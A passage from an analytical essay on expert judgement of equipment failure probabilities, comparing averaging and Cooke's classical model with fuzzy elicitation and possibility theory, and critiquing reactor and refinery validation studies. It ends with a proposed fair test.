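Bolger and Rowe's objection is most serious when a single expert gets all the weight, because the study then discards whatever the overconfident engineer knew about valves. It matters less when several experts share the weight. A workshop before the final answers would also help, since the engineer could pass on that knowledge and then widen the ranges.

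### The case for a plain average

Averaging often works because people's errors partly cancel. Suppose the older alarm failed 40 times in 10,000 tests. If one expert estimates 20 failures and another 60, the average is exactly right. If they estimate 60 and 80, the average is 70, which is 30 too high, the same as their average error. The error of the average is therefore never larger than the experts' average error, and it is smaller whenever their estimates lie on both sides of the truth. Rae and Alexander cite a 1989 review in which Clemen found that combining forecasts always improved them and that a plain average was often the best method.

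Averaging experts' answers can't remove an error they all share, however the experts are weighted. For a study in which 20 experts answered 16 seed questions about ice sheets, Nane and Cooke recorded where the true value fell in each expert's distribution. The question accounted for 55% of the variation in that position, and the expert for less than 2%. If a true value was surprisingly high for one expert, it was usually high for the others too.

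The analyst should average the experts' distributions, because averaging their percentiles gives misleading results. Cooke and colleagues illustrate this with one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither expert believes in. Averaging the distributions gives a range of about 0 to 11, which preserves the disagreement. In 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the ranges produced by averaging percentiles failed a calibration test at the 5% level. The standard fuzzy procedure similarly averages the corners of the experts' triangles.

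Asking experts for ranges helps even an analyst who wants only a single number. US health officials asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such forecasts, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from taking the median of the equally weighted combination, and 1.65 times the error with scored weights. One reason is that a few extreme estimates can shift a simple average a lot. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts' errors include so many extreme values that their average may not stabilize as more experts are added.

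An equally weighted combination also takes less work. Most of the studies that Cooke and Goossens collected took one to three person-months, partly because someone had to find the seed questions. But without seed questions, nobody will know whether the combined range can be trusted. A sensible compromise is to include them, use equal weights and report how the combination scored.

### Events too rare to test

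Analysts have used the classical model on many subjects with no record of failures. Cooke's list of applications from 2006 to 2015 includes melting ice sheets, earthquake and volcanic hazards at possible sites for radioactive waste in Japan, and the risk that chronic wasting disease passes from deer to people. The model also supported decisions on the island of Montserrat during a volcanic eruption that lasted from 1995 to 2018.

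Each of these fields offered measurements that could serve as seed questions, but for very rare failures no closely related measurements exist. To confirm with the usual 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in a million demands, an engineer would need about three million demands without a failure. A good score on alarms that fail a few times in 10,000 tests doesn't show whether an expert can tell one in a million from one in a hundred million when judging a reactor vessel. Rae and Alexander note that even the least demanding failure targets for safety-critical systems are too low for anyone to demonstrate. Experts on such systems never find out whether they were right, so they can't learn from experience to judge better.

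The calibration score also ignores how far true values fall above an expert's 95th percentile, because it only counts how many do. An expert whose 95th percentile for a pump is 10 failures in 10,000 starts gets the same mark whether the true figure is 11 or 5,000. In a fault tree, that difference could separate a tolerable risk from a disastrous one.

The analyst can try to break the rare event into more common ones, as a fault tree does. Inspectors miss cracks often enough for someone to have counted, so the analyst can ask seed questions about missed cracks, whereas nobody can test a judgement about how often a vessel bursts. Rae and Alexander report mixed evidence on whether breaking a forecast into parts improves it. Errors in the parts may cancel, but the model that joins them may be wrong, or the experts may misunderstand which part a question is about. The analyst also needs to know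 how strongly the parts depend on one another, and Cooke and Goossens regard dependence as perhaps the greatest unsolved problem in elicitation.

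## Is a membership grade a sound measure of uncertainty?

An analyst can eventually compare an expert's failure probability of 0.7 with what happens, but it is much less clear what evidence would count for or against a membership grade of 0.7. Zadeh (2002) recalls in *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic* that people asked how fuzzy sets relate to probability almost as soon as the 1965 paper appeared, and that some thought probability could do the same things as well or better. Zadeh regarded the two as complementary. Two interpretations from this debate make a grade a sound measure of uncertainty, but the standard fuzzy procedure for failure probabilities follows neither. One treats the grade as an upper limit on a probability, and the other treats it as the chance that someone would use a particular word.

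### A tall person and a coin

Suppose John is 183 cm tall. It is unclear whether he counts as "tall", and measuring him to the millimetre wouldn't settle it. A fuzzy set might give 183 cm a grade of 0.7. With a coin toss, the meaning of "heads" is clear, but we don't know how the coin will land. Once it lands, the probability of heads changes from 0.5 to 1 or 0, whereas John's grade stays at 0.7 whatever else we learn about him.

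A missing failure rate has a definite value that is unknown. A storage tank's alarm fails in some proportion of tests, perhaps 8 in 10,000, and enough testing would reveal it. Vagueness arises only when a foreman describes that rate as "low".

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who did much to develop Zadeh's theory of possibility, make a similar distinction in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, a reply to critics. If we know that Mary is 30, the membership grade of age 30 in "young" measures how true it is that Mary is young. If we know only that Mary is young, "Mary is 30" is either true or false, and the same grade measures how possible it is, which is the reading fuzzy elicitation needs.

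A statement can be both vague and uncertain. Zadeh (1985), in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, gives the example "it is very likely that Mary is young", asks how likely it then is that Mary is not very young, and argues that conventional probability can't handle such questions. But a fault tree needs the failure rate itself, and the relevant dispute is about which numbers should represent our ignorance of that rate.

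### What probabilists ask of a number

In *The anatomy of the squizzel* (2004), Roger Cooke, who developed the classical model for scoring experts, argues that a membership grade needs an operational definition, a rule that connects the number to something people can observe. He describes asking Dubois how many legs a squizzel has, and Dubois replying that Cooke would first have to say what a squizzel is. Cooke has the same response when someone asks for John's membership in the set of tall people. If Bob says it is 0.7057, but this doesn't commit him to any statement without the word "fuzzy", Cooke considers the number meaningless.

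Your probability for an event can be defined by the bets you would make. Suppose a ticket pays €1 if the alarm fails next year and nothing otherwise. Your probability of failure is the price in euros at which you would as readily buy the ticket as sell it. Cooke prefers a version by the statistician Leonard Savage, which uses choices instead of prices. If you would rather have a prize that depends on the alarm failing than the same prize depending on the pump failing, you think the alarm is more likely to fail. Savage proved that if your choices are consistent in certain ways, exactly one set of probabilities represents your beliefs.

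People who bet using numbers that break the rules of probability can lose money whatever happens. Possibility theory allows someone to give "the alarm fails" a possibility of 0.7 and "the alarm works" a possibility of 1. If they treat these numbers as prices in euros for tickets that each return €1 if the statement is true, they would pay €1.70 for two tickets that together return exactly €1.

The same thing happens if we score the numbers as forecasts. Let the penalty be the sum of the squared distances between each number and its outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. If the alarm fails, the penalty is 0.3² + 1² = 1.09, and if it works, it is 0.7² + 0² = 0.49. Forecasts of 0.35 and 0.65 would have had lower penalties in both cases, 0.845 and 0.245. The statistician Dennis Lindley used scoring rules to argue for probability in *The Probability Approach to the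 Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), and challenged supporters of fuzzy logic to find anything that probability couldn't do better. In *The philosophy of statistics* (2000), he still held that uncertainties can combine only by the rules of probability.

In 1985 the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman made a more abstract case in *In Defense of Probability*, which lists a few requirements for any measure of plausibility. It should be a single number, fall for a claim's negation when it rises for the claim, and not depend on the order in which we consider the evidence. The physicist Richard Cox had shown that any measure meeting such requirements is equivalent to probability, so fuzzy set theory must break at least one of them.

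Dubois and Prade accept Cox's proof but reject its premise that the number for a claim fixes the number for its negation. They think we need two numbers, one for how possible a claim is and one for how certain. This also answers the point about prices and penalties, because a possibility of 0.7 is not meant as a price or a forecast. I find this defence sound, but it has a drawback.

Anyone who relies on this defence has to treat the 0.7 as a limit and can't later use it as a forecast.

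Cooke also objects to the rule that the grade of "A and B" is the smaller of the two grades. If an email comes from a stranger called Quincy, we might give "Quincy is a man" and "Quincy is a woman" 0.5 each, and the rule then gives 0.5 to Quincy being both. Dubois and Prade had answered a similar complaint from Cheeseman by pointing out that in possibility theory, the possibility of "A and B" is at most the smaller of the two, and equals it only in special cases, such as when A and B concern unrelated quantities. The possibility that Quincy is both is 0. The objection applies to analysts who use the minimum everywhere, not to possibility theory itself.

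### What would show that 0.7 is wrong?

A single event cannot refute a probability of 0.7, but if an expert gives 0.7 to each of a hundred independent events and only 45 happen, the expert is badly calibrated.

If a grade of 0.7 is a possibility, it is an upper limit on the probability. Among a hundred events given that grade, 45 or even ten occurring would be no evidence against it, but 90 occurring would be. An analyst who gave every event a possibility of 1 could never be wrong, so a fair test would also have to reward tight limits, as Cooke's information score rewards narrow ranges. *Building on Foundations*, Nane and Hanea's (2021) interview with Cooke, records his suggestion that people use "numbers that make you happy" if any grade is as good as another. He complains that supporters of fuzzy and imprecise methods have not said what a good assessment is or measured how well their methods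 perform.

Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), who support possibility theory, acknowledge in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory* that it had lacked the operational definitions that Bayesians had long possessed, and they derive possibilities from bets. The same bets can come from different states of knowledge. Someone may bet evenly on two outcomes because they know the process is random, or because they know nothing. To avoid assuming too much, the analyst picks the least committed belief that fits the bets, which is a possibility distribution. To calculate an outcome's possibility, the analyst compares its betting probability with that of every outcome, including itself, and adds up the smaller value from each comparison.

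For example, suppose a foreman's bets imply probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 that the alarm's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, or above 1 in 100. The possibility of the middle range is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the lowest and highest ranges have possibilities of 1 and 0.3. This 0.7 has a definite meaning, and evidence against the foreman's bets would be evidence against it. But the analyst needs the bets to calculate it, and fuzzy elicitation starts from words to avoid asking for bets.

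The alarm's possibility score of 0.283 has no such backing. It came from triangles that an analyst drew over a scale with no observable unit, so no observation of the alarm could show that the score should have been 0.4. Only the failure probability that Onisawa's formula returns can be tested.

### Does one probability hide ignorance?

The best argument for going beyond a single probability is that one number doesn't show how much the expert knows. Dubois and Prade compare a coin that nobody has examined with one that has landed heads half the time in a million tosses. The probability of heads is 0.5 for both, but a few more tosses could change our minds only about the first.

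Cheeseman has a similar example, a box that prints decimal digits. Before it prints anything, the probability that the next digit is 7 is 0.1. If 7 makes up 1,000 of the first 10,000 digits, the probability is still 0.1, but its standard deviation has shrunk to about 0.003. Cheeseman argues that the standard deviation matters only if we could gather more evidence before deciding; otherwise, 0.1 is enough. Similarly, an engineer who can't test the alarm needs only its average failure probability, while one who could pay for a thousand tests also needs to know how uncertain that average is. Both numbers come from an ordinary probability distribution over the rate.

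Choosing a distribution is harder when experts know almost nothing. Suppose they know only that the rate lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. If we spread the probability evenly over the rates, the chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 is 91%. If we spread it evenly over the powers of ten, the chance is 50%. Cheeseman discusses the same difficulty with a ship lost in the Atlantic, which we could assume is equally likely to be in any square mile or at any latitude. Cheeseman answers that background knowledge usually settles the choice. For instance, if we know that the ship was ordered to sail to some latitude but couldn't make out which, we would treat all latitudes as equally likely. Engineers facing a new type of alarm may have no such knowledge. An honest answer would then be a range, which possibility theory can supply.

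### Possibilities as limits on probabilities

A triangular membership function defined directly on the failure rate can represent a set of probability distributions. The possibility of a claim is the highest membership grade among the rates that would make it true. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility that it is false. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, explain that the claim's probability must lie between its necessity and its possibility.

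Suppose the triangle for the alarm is (2, 8, 20) failures per 10,000 tests.

| Claim about the rate | Lowest probability (necessity) | Highest probability (possibility) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 17 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Between 5 and 14 | 0.5 | 1 |
| At most 8 | 0 | 1 |

A rate of 17 has a grade of (20 − 17)/12 = 0.25, and every higher rate has a lower grade, so the chance of a rate above 17 is at most 25%. No rate outside the range from 5 to 14 has a grade above 0.5, so the chance that the true rate lies inside that range is at least 50%. In general, the alpha-cut contains the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − alpha. The cut at 0.05, for example, runs from 2.3 to 19.4 and contains the true rate with a probability of at least 95%. The last row shows that the triangle sets no limit on the chance that the rate is on a given side of the peak.

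Many distributions satisfy all these limits. Three examples spread the probability evenly from 2 to 20, from 2 to 8 and from 8 to 20, and have averages of 11, 5 and 14. No distribution in the set has an average below 5 or above 14. The average rate is also the probability that the alarm fails in its next test, so the triangle puts that probability between 0.0005 and 0.0014.

An expert can supply these limits without anyone drawing a triangular membership function. Suppose the foreman is at least 50% sure that the rate is between 5 and 14, and at least 90% sure that it is between 3 and 18. Rates in the inner range get a grade of 1, those between the two ranges get 0.5, and the rest get 0.1. These grades can be tested over many questions, since no more than about half of the true values should fall outside the inner ranges and no more than a tenth outside the outer ones.

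The argument about sure losses does not rule out these limits either. *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment* (Aven and Zio, 2010) describes a betting interpretation by the statistician Peter Walley, in which the lower limit is the highest price at which you would certainly buy a ticket and the upper limit is the lowest price at which you would certainly sell it. If a ticket paid €1 when the rate was above 17, you would sell it for 25 cents or more but would not commit yourself to buying it at any price. Nobody can use these prices to guarantee you a loss, because possibility and necessity are coherent limits in Walley's theory.

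### What Onisawa's formula throws away

Kabir and Papadopoulos write that the possibility of a failure may be an upper bound on its probability, but they then give Onisawa's formula for deriving the probability from the possibility. These are very different uses of the same number. If the alarm's score of 0.283 is an upper bound, the alarm fails at most 28.3% of the time, which is surely true but hardly useful. The formula converts the score to 0.00073, a precise value that no upper bound could justify.

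Zadeh's breakfast example shows that no formula can convert possibility to probability in general. Hans eating one, two, three or four eggs has a possibility of 1 in each case, but the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. A formula that uses only the possibility must give all four the same probability, and Onisawa's gives each a probability of 1. Zadeh described the connection as loose, in that less possible events tend to be less probable but not the other way round.

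An analyst who trusts the formula could at least keep the range by converting the whole triangle instead of its centroid. The alarm's merged triangle, (0.083, 0.283, 0.483), then becomes a curve over failure probabilities from 0.0000076 to 0.0044. If that curve is read as a set of probability distributions, the alarm's average failure probability could be anywhere between about 0.0002 and 0.002. If the company accepts nothing above 0.001, the single figure of 0.00073 passes, but the range extends to both sides of the limit, so the experts' answers aren't enough to tell whether the alarm is acceptable. Even this range depends on the analyst's triangles, which nobody drew as confidence limits.

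An analyst who needs a single figure can get one from a possibility distribution without Onisawa's formula. The bets that Dubois and colleagues start from correspond one-to-one with possibilities, so the analyst can recover the bets by spreading probability evenly over each alpha-cut and averaging across the cuts. For the triangle (2, 8, 20), this gives a mean of 9.5 failures per 10,000 tests, halfway between the limits of 5 and 14.

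### What decision makers need

Aven and Zio consider the dispute from the viewpoint of the people who must approve or reject a plant. They accept the complaint that a probability can hide ignorance. An analyst can always assign a probability, but two probabilities of 0.7 look the same even if one rests on plenty of data and the other on almost none. Some events also have no failure rate, because a rate requires a population of similar cases. Aven and Zio think it makes no sense to speak of such a population for a terrorist attack.

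They ask that an analysis not add information that nobody has, so an expert's bare range does not justify spreading probability evenly across it. They also ask that it show clearly what the analysts believe. A single figure from Onisawa's formula meets neither requirement, because it is more precise than anything the experts said and isn't a probability that any of them stated.

Their example is a reactor's standby liquid control system, whose failure probability they calculate from a fault tree in three ways. With probability distributions for the component failure rates, the failure probability has a mean of 0.0179 and a 95% chance of being below 0.0603. With possibility distributions, its most possible value is 0.0334, and the chance that it is between 0.0012 and 0.0725 is at least 95%. With a mixture of the two, the chance that it is at most 0.01 is between 0.214 and 0.608.

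A decision maker with a safety limit of 0.01 might find that last answer frustrating. Aven and Zio expect the decision maker to ask the analysts for their own probability, since they are regarded as the experts. They also report Lindley's objection that intervals are needlessly complicated. Other Bayesians compare a probability to an instrument reading, where we record a true value between 3.126 and 3.135 as 3.13. The comparison is fair for narrow intervals, but replacing 0.214 to 0.608 with 0.4 would hide that the analysts can't say whether the system probably meets the limit.

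Aven and Zio recommend keeping probability as the main language and adding sensitivity analyses, written assessments of the assumptions and, where they help, intervals. They found previous attempts to use alternatives to probability in risk assessment extremely difficult to understand and likely to add more confusion than insight. They would leave out the alternative theories' terminology and state every result as a probability, such as "at least 95%". They would judge any method by how faithfully it represents what people know, how much it costs, how much confidence it gives the decision maker and what it adds to the discussion. Verbal judgements cost little to collect, but reducing a fuzzy result to one number represents what the experts know poorly.

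Possibility theorists have since moved closer to probability theory. In their 2015 survey, Dubois and Prade say that asking how to measure membership grades is hardly meaningful until someone has said how to interpret them, and they treat numerical possibilities mainly as limits on probabilities. In June 2026 the mathematician Jeremie Houssineau, in *What should we update?*, presented possibility theory to researchers on imprecise probability as part of their own subject. These developments do not justify the usual practice in fault-tree analysis, where analysts use triangular membership functions without treating them as limits on probabilities.

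### Treating a word as evidence

A membership grade can also serve as a likelihood in an ordinary probability calculation, meaning the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true. Dubois and Prade credit the idea to Ellen Hisdal, who suggested that a word like "young" may have a sharp meaning for each person and look fuzzy only across a group. If 70% of people would call a 28-year-old young, then 28 has a membership grade of 0.7 in "young".

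Cheeseman had proposed treating a grade as the probability of "young" given the age. Dubois and Prade objected that once we know the age, a sharply defined "young" is either true or false, so its probability is 0 or 1. Hisdal's reading avoids this objection because the uncertain event is someone *saying* "young". For the alarm, the grade of a failure rate is the chance that the foreman would say "low" if that were the true rate. We can check this grade by asking a hundred foremen about equipment whose records show that rate and counting how many say "low".

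Bayes' rule then shows how much the word should change our estimate. Suppose we estimate the starting probabilities below from records of similar alarms, and the chances of a foreman saying "low" from a survey of foremen.

| Failure rate | Probability before | Chance of hearing "low" | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

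The analyst multiplies the two middle columns row by row and divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.51. The average failure probability falls from 0.0035 to 0.0012, mostly because "low" makes a rate of 1 in 100 unlikely. The foreman only has to say one word, and the analyst needs neither a defuzzifier nor Onisawa's formula.

A second foreman who independently says "low" would reduce the average further, to about 0.0007. In the standard fuzzy procedure, a second "low" changes nothing, because the average of two identical triangles is the same triangle. If both foremen learned about the alarm from the same manual, the second answer adds little and the Bayesian calculation overstates the reduction. An analyst can allow for this by raising the second foreman's chance of saying "low" at every rate.

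The method needs a starting distribution for the failure rate, which can be hard to supply because people use fuzzy elicitation when data are scarce. Dubois and Prade show that when nothing is known about the rate beforehand, the possibility of each rate equals its membership grade, which is Zadeh's postulate. But for most equipment, a reliability database gives at least a rough idea of how often similar parts fail, and using it is better than assuming no prior knowledge. The probability that an expert would choose each word at a given failure rate is harder to obtain, because it requires asking engineers about real failure rates. The triangular membership functions on a typical safety scale do not come from such a survey.

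## Has fuzzy elicitation been tested against recorded failures?

Fuzzy elicitation has hardly been tested against recorded failures. A proper test would ask real experts to describe in words equipment whose failures have been counted, then compare the probabilities converted from those descriptions with the counts. Purba's comparisons with American reactor records used imaginary experts. The refinery team interviewed real experts but compared their answers only with handbook figures, not with the refinery's own failure history.

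### Fifteen reactor events and five imagined experts

The recorded values in Purba's first comparison come from *Reliability Study* (Wierman, Beck and colleagues, 2001), which analysed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission how the system that shuts down Babcock & Wilcox reactors performed from 1984 to 1998. Purba took failure probabilities for 15 events from it. They range from 0.041 in a million, for half or more of the control rods failing to insert, to 610 in a million, for the failure of a device that trips a circuit breaker.

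Five experts then chose words from Purba's seven-word scale. Purba averaged the triangular fuzzy numbers for those words, defuzzified the averages with five different methods and applied Onisawa's formula. Purba scored each result by dividing the difference between the estimate and the recorded value by the recorded value.

| Defuzzifier | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Area technique | 0.01 | 0.24 |
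| Area between the centroid and the origin | 0.16 | 3.3 |
| Left and right ranking | 50 | 1,211 |
| Centroid | 56 | 628 |
| Distance to the centroid | 93 | 36,785 |

An error of 628 means the estimate was 629 times the recorded value. Purba concluded that the area technique was the most suitable and that fuzzy failure rates are very good alternatives to probabilities when historical data are missing.

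But nobody answered the questionnaire. Purba introduced the panel with "Let us assume that we ask five experts" and supplied all 75 answers.

The answers don't fit Purba's own definitions either. The thesis assigns each word a range of probabilities, so we can work out which word an expert who knew the records would have chosen. The trip breaker fails 18 times in a million, which counts as "reasonably high". Three of the imagined experts call it "reasonably low" and two call it "moderate", but the area technique turns those answers into 16.8 in a million, an error of 7%. Across all 15 events, 14 of the 75 answers match the right range, 60 are too low and one is too high.

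If the five experts knew every recorded value and followed the definitions, they would all call the trip breaker "reasonably high", and the method would return 344 in a million, 19 times the recorded value. The method would overestimate all 15 events, by 15% at best, thirtyfold at worst and typically about fivefold. The small errors reported in the thesis therefore depend on the experts understating the failure rates by just the right amount.

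The comparison of defuzzifiers has the same weakness. For the device that trips the breaker, four of the imagined experts say "high" and one says "reasonably high", which favours the area technique. If all five had said "reasonably low", the centroid would have given 620 in a million, against a record of 610. No set of answers would let the centroid match the two rarest events, because its lowest result on this scale is 0.23 in a million. Purba had also drawn the triangles by checking the results they gave with the area technique, so the scale was fitted to that technique before the other four defuzzifiers were tested on it.

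Relative error is also a poor score for a safety analysis, where underestimating a failure probability is more dangerous than overestimating it. It has no upper limit when an estimate is too high, but can never exceed 1 when an estimate is too low. A method that gave every component a failure probability of zero would score exactly 1 on all 15 events and beat the centroid on each of them.

### Thirty-seven events with answers chosen to fit

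Purba's second comparison used 37 events from the shutdown system of reactors built by another company, Combustion Engineering. The records again cover 1984 to 1998, and the *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* describes the analysis behind them. Seven equally weighted experts chose the words, and Purba used only the area technique. For 35 of the events, the relative error was between 0.006 and 0.27.

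These experts were imaginary as well, and this time Purba explains where their answers came from. A note under the table calls them illustrative and gives their purpose as "to obtain the closest match failure rates to the known best estimate values". In a companion article, *An Intelligent System by Fuzzy Reliability Algorithm in Fault Tree Analysis*, Purba, Lu and Zhang add that they generated the answers through simulation. So the procedure started with the recorded rate and searched for the words that would reproduce it. Seven experts choosing from seven words can give 1,716 different combinations of answers, enough to come close to almost any rate the method can produce.

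The method's match with recorded failures is weak evidence that it works, as one event shows. The thesis gives a recorded probability of 26 in a million for two of three trip units failing together while the fourth is out for maintenance. Its imagined experts answer "moderate" four times and "reasonably low" three times, and the method returns 26.2 in a million. The companion article gives the recorded probability of the same event as 0.26 in a million, probably by mistake, since the thesis gives a lower bound of 1.1 in a million. In the article, the experts' answers are mostly "low", with one "very low", and the method returns 0.26 in a million. The result is within 1% of the recorded value both times, although the two recorded values differ by a factor of 100.

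The method could fail only where its rating scale had no term high enough. All seven experts rate the failure probability of two devices that calculate whether the reactor core is within its limits as "very high", the top of the scale, which gives 0.00103. The recorded probabilities are 0.0076 and 0.0027. Purba reports relative errors of 0.86 and 0.62, which sound small for estimates that are too low by factors of seven and nearly three. The first estimate is also below the lower bound of the record.

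Purba and colleagues then put the converted probabilities into the full fault tree. The probability that the shutdown system fails was 5.2 in a million, against 5.7 in a million from the plant data. About 85% of that figure comes from one event, the failure of two of the four trip relays, so the total agrees mainly because the search had matched that event. The fuzzy uncertainty range, 4.5 to 9.0 in a million, is much narrower than the range of 0.88 to 17 from the plant data, even though the fuzzy range comes from seven hypothetical experts judging equipment assumed to have no failure data and the other comes from fifteen years of records.

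The records also call for some caution. The study puts the chance that half of the 36 control rods fail together at 0.036 in a million, or once in 28 million demands. No fleet of reactors could have had enough demands in fifteen years to measure a rate that low, so much of the figure must come from a model, and its upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of nearly 190. The fuzzy method's 18% error on this event therefore measures how closely it agrees with another estimate.

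The exercise shows that the scale is fine enough to express most of the recorded rates if the right words are chosen, but it gives no evidence that engineers would choose those words. Purba accepts part of this, writing that the errors would grow if the experts' knowledge differed a lot, and that analysts should use historical data where they exist. Purba and colleagues draw a less careful conclusion in the companion article, writing that the results confirm that experts' evaluations can agree well with real plant data. They had simulated those evaluations, as they explain four pages earlier.

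In the abstract of *A fuzzy reliability assessment of basic events of fault trees* (2014), Purba and three co-authors report comparing the method's output with actual failure probabilities from nuclear plants, and call the method a suitable alternative when data are unavailable. The article presumably relies on the same hypothetical experts' answers as the corresponding thesis chapter, which has almost the same title and conclusion. The abstract doesn't mention that the experts were hypothetical, so a reader of the journal literature could easily miss the problem.

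### Four real experts and a handbook

The refinery study is a better source because four people actually judged its 32 basic events. Bakbaki and colleagues also calculated conventional probabilities for 28 of them from published failure rates, mainly in OREDA and a standard reference work on loss prevention. They don't report how well these agree with their fuzzy estimates. The first column of numbers below compares their published estimates with the conventional probabilities. The second repeats the calculation from the same experts' words, using the centroid instead of the area technique.

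| | Area technique | Centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 10 of the handbook | 12 of 28 | 4 of 28 |
| More than a factor of 100 away | 15 of 28 | 12 of 28 |
| Typical (median) gap | about 130-fold | about 70-fold |
| Estimates below the handbook | 18 of 28 | 3 of 28 |

Neither version generally comes close to the handbook figures, and changing the defuzzifier turns a method that mostly gives figures below the handbook's into one that almost always gives figures above them. The published fuzzy results agree better with the handbook on the order of the events, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The experts evidently knew something about which failures were more common, but the conversion lost most of what they may have known about how common each one was.

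The largest gap is for the air preheater, which warms the air on its way to the burner. Handbook data put its chance of blocking at 0.05, and the panel's verbal ratings give 0.00000013, about 375,000 times lower. The blower and the emergency valve also have handbook figures far above the fuzzy ones. The published importance figures imply that any one of these three failures can shut down the burner. If the handbook figures are yearly, the burner's chance of shutting down is at least 0.16 per year, or once in about six years. The fuzzy analysis gives once in 2,100 years, over 300 times less often. The handbook data are enough to set this minimum because missing events can only raise the total in a tree of AND and OR gates, although Bakbaki and colleagues write that the conventional approach could not produce a figure for the shutdown because four basic events had no data.

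This also changes how much a standby blower would help. According to the fuzzy analysis, the blower accounts for 94% of the shutdown risk. On the handbook figures for these three failures, eliminating blower failures would cut the risk by a little under half, because the preheater and the valve could still fail.

Handbook data can't settle whether the panel was wrong, because OREDA averages over offshore equipment, and a refinery's staff may know that their own preheater runs on clean air and never clogs. Leaving out the eight figures that the team doubted, all for blocked pipes, removes some of the disagreement, but the largest gaps remain. Of the remaining 20 events, 11 have figures within a factor of 10 of each other and nine have figures more than 100 times apart. The fuzzy figure is the lower one in all nine.

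The handbook column may also mix two measures, the chance that an item fails within a given period and the share of time that a repairable item is out of action. Bakbaki and colleagues describe a formula for each. The emergency valve has a handbook probability of 0.039 of failing closed, while two other valves with the same type of label, which all four experts rated identically, have 0.000058. A valve that fails about once in 25 years and takes half a day to repair has a 4% chance of failing in a year and is out of action for about 0.006% of the time. Those numbers are so close to the two handbook figures that the team may well have used one formula for the emergency valve and the other for the rest. In that case the good agreement on most of the valves is partly a coincidence, because the panel's yearly figures happen to be close to the handbook's figures for time out of action.

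The refinery's own history would be much more informative. Going 25 years without a burner shutdown from any of these three causes would have a probability of about 1% if the handbook is right, while having even one such shutdown in that time would have a probability of about 1% if the fuzzy result is right. Asking whether the blower, the preheater or the emergency valve had ever stopped the burner would therefore have come close to deciding between them. The supervisor on the panel had between 20 and 30 years of experience and might have known the answer without looking it up.

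### What a review of complicated methods found

Very few published studies seem to compare real experts' verbal judgements with recorded failures. The hospital study that checked a team's ratings against incident reports did not use fuzzy processing. The broadest evidence on fuzzy processing is therefore Rae and Alexander's review of research on expert judgement from psychology, economics, forecasting and safety.

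They found no evidence that fuzzy processing, neural networks or any other complicated treatment of expert judgements beats simple ways of combining them. They object to papers that use elaborate methods to rank one cargo ship risk above another, or to call one company safer than another, without showing that the methods work, and they write that they "would like this researcher behaviour to stop."

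Rae and Alexander did not test fuzzy methods against simple averages, and they don't describe anyone else doing so. They looked for proof of better accuracy and found papers that claimed other benefits instead. Their clearest example is a review of more than thirty papers on maritime accidents that feed expert opinion into Bayesian networks. Most of the papers suggested that the method was more objective or less biased, but none showed that it was more accurate. Rae and Alexander say that the fuzzy variants of such techniques are in the same position.

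Rae and Alexander take seriously the idea that some method should beat a plain average. One reason is that averaged probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. A component that almost never fails has a true probability of failure near 0, so errors in the experts' estimates can push the average up much further than down. Rae and Alexander cite Baron, Mellers and colleagues, who found in 2014 that averaged forecasts came closer to reality after a correction that moved them towards 0% or 100%. Onisawa's formula similarly turns a middling possibility score into a small probability. Baron's group could check their correction against what happened, but the constants in Onisawa's formula have had no comparable check. Some transformation of the experts' average may well help, but it should be fitted to outcomes.

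Rae and Alexander also argue that an elaborate calculation makes the result look more trustworthy without making it more accurate, when experts are usually overconfident already. The calculation hides the assumptions as well, and may use the experts' answers in ways they would reject. The refinery panel might well have rejected the published figure for the blower, but there is no sign in the paper that anyone asked them.

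Fuzzy elicitation can be tested on equipment with failure records, even though people use it only where data are missing, so the missing data do not justify the shortage of tests. An expert can say "fairly low" about a pump with a long maintenance record as easily as about a new alarm. For more than thirty years, Cooke's group has used equipment with records to test experts who answer in numbers.

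### What a fair test would look like

A useful test would fit into one large plant or a group of similar ones, and would go roughly like this:

1. **Equipment.** The analyst picks 45 kinds of failure that the maintenance records cover well, with probabilities from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 per demand. Each should have at least ten recorded failures, which fixes the true rate to within a factor of about two. Fifteen of them are for fitting the scale and 30 are for the test.
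2. **Experts.** About twenty engineers, technicians and operators take part without access to the records. Every question states the period or occasion it refers to. The analyst has to guard the answers better than in the Australian defence study.
3. **Two formats.** Each expert judges half of the 30 test failures in words and the other half in percentiles (5th, 50th and 95th). The analyst assigns the halves and the order at random. Every failure then gets answers of both kinds from comparable people, and nobody judges the same one twice, which would let the first answer colour the second.
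4. **Fixed rules.** Before collecting the test answers, the analyst writes down the triangles, the weights, the defuzzifier, the formula and the method of scoring. Trying several versions is fine as long as the analyst names them all in advance and reports them all.

The choice of comparison methods matters as much as the test procedure. The first method averages the distributions from the experts' percentile answers with equal weights, which takes little work and has a good record. The second uses the same words as the fuzzy method without the fuzzy mathematics. The analyst looks up which of the 15 fitting failures the experts called "low", takes the typical recorded rate of those failures, and uses it whenever a test failure is called "low". If this table does as well as triangles and Onisawa's formula, the words are useful but the fuzzy mathematics adds nothing. The third ignores the experts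 and gives every failure the same middling probability, so a method that can't beat it gains nothing from the experts' answers.

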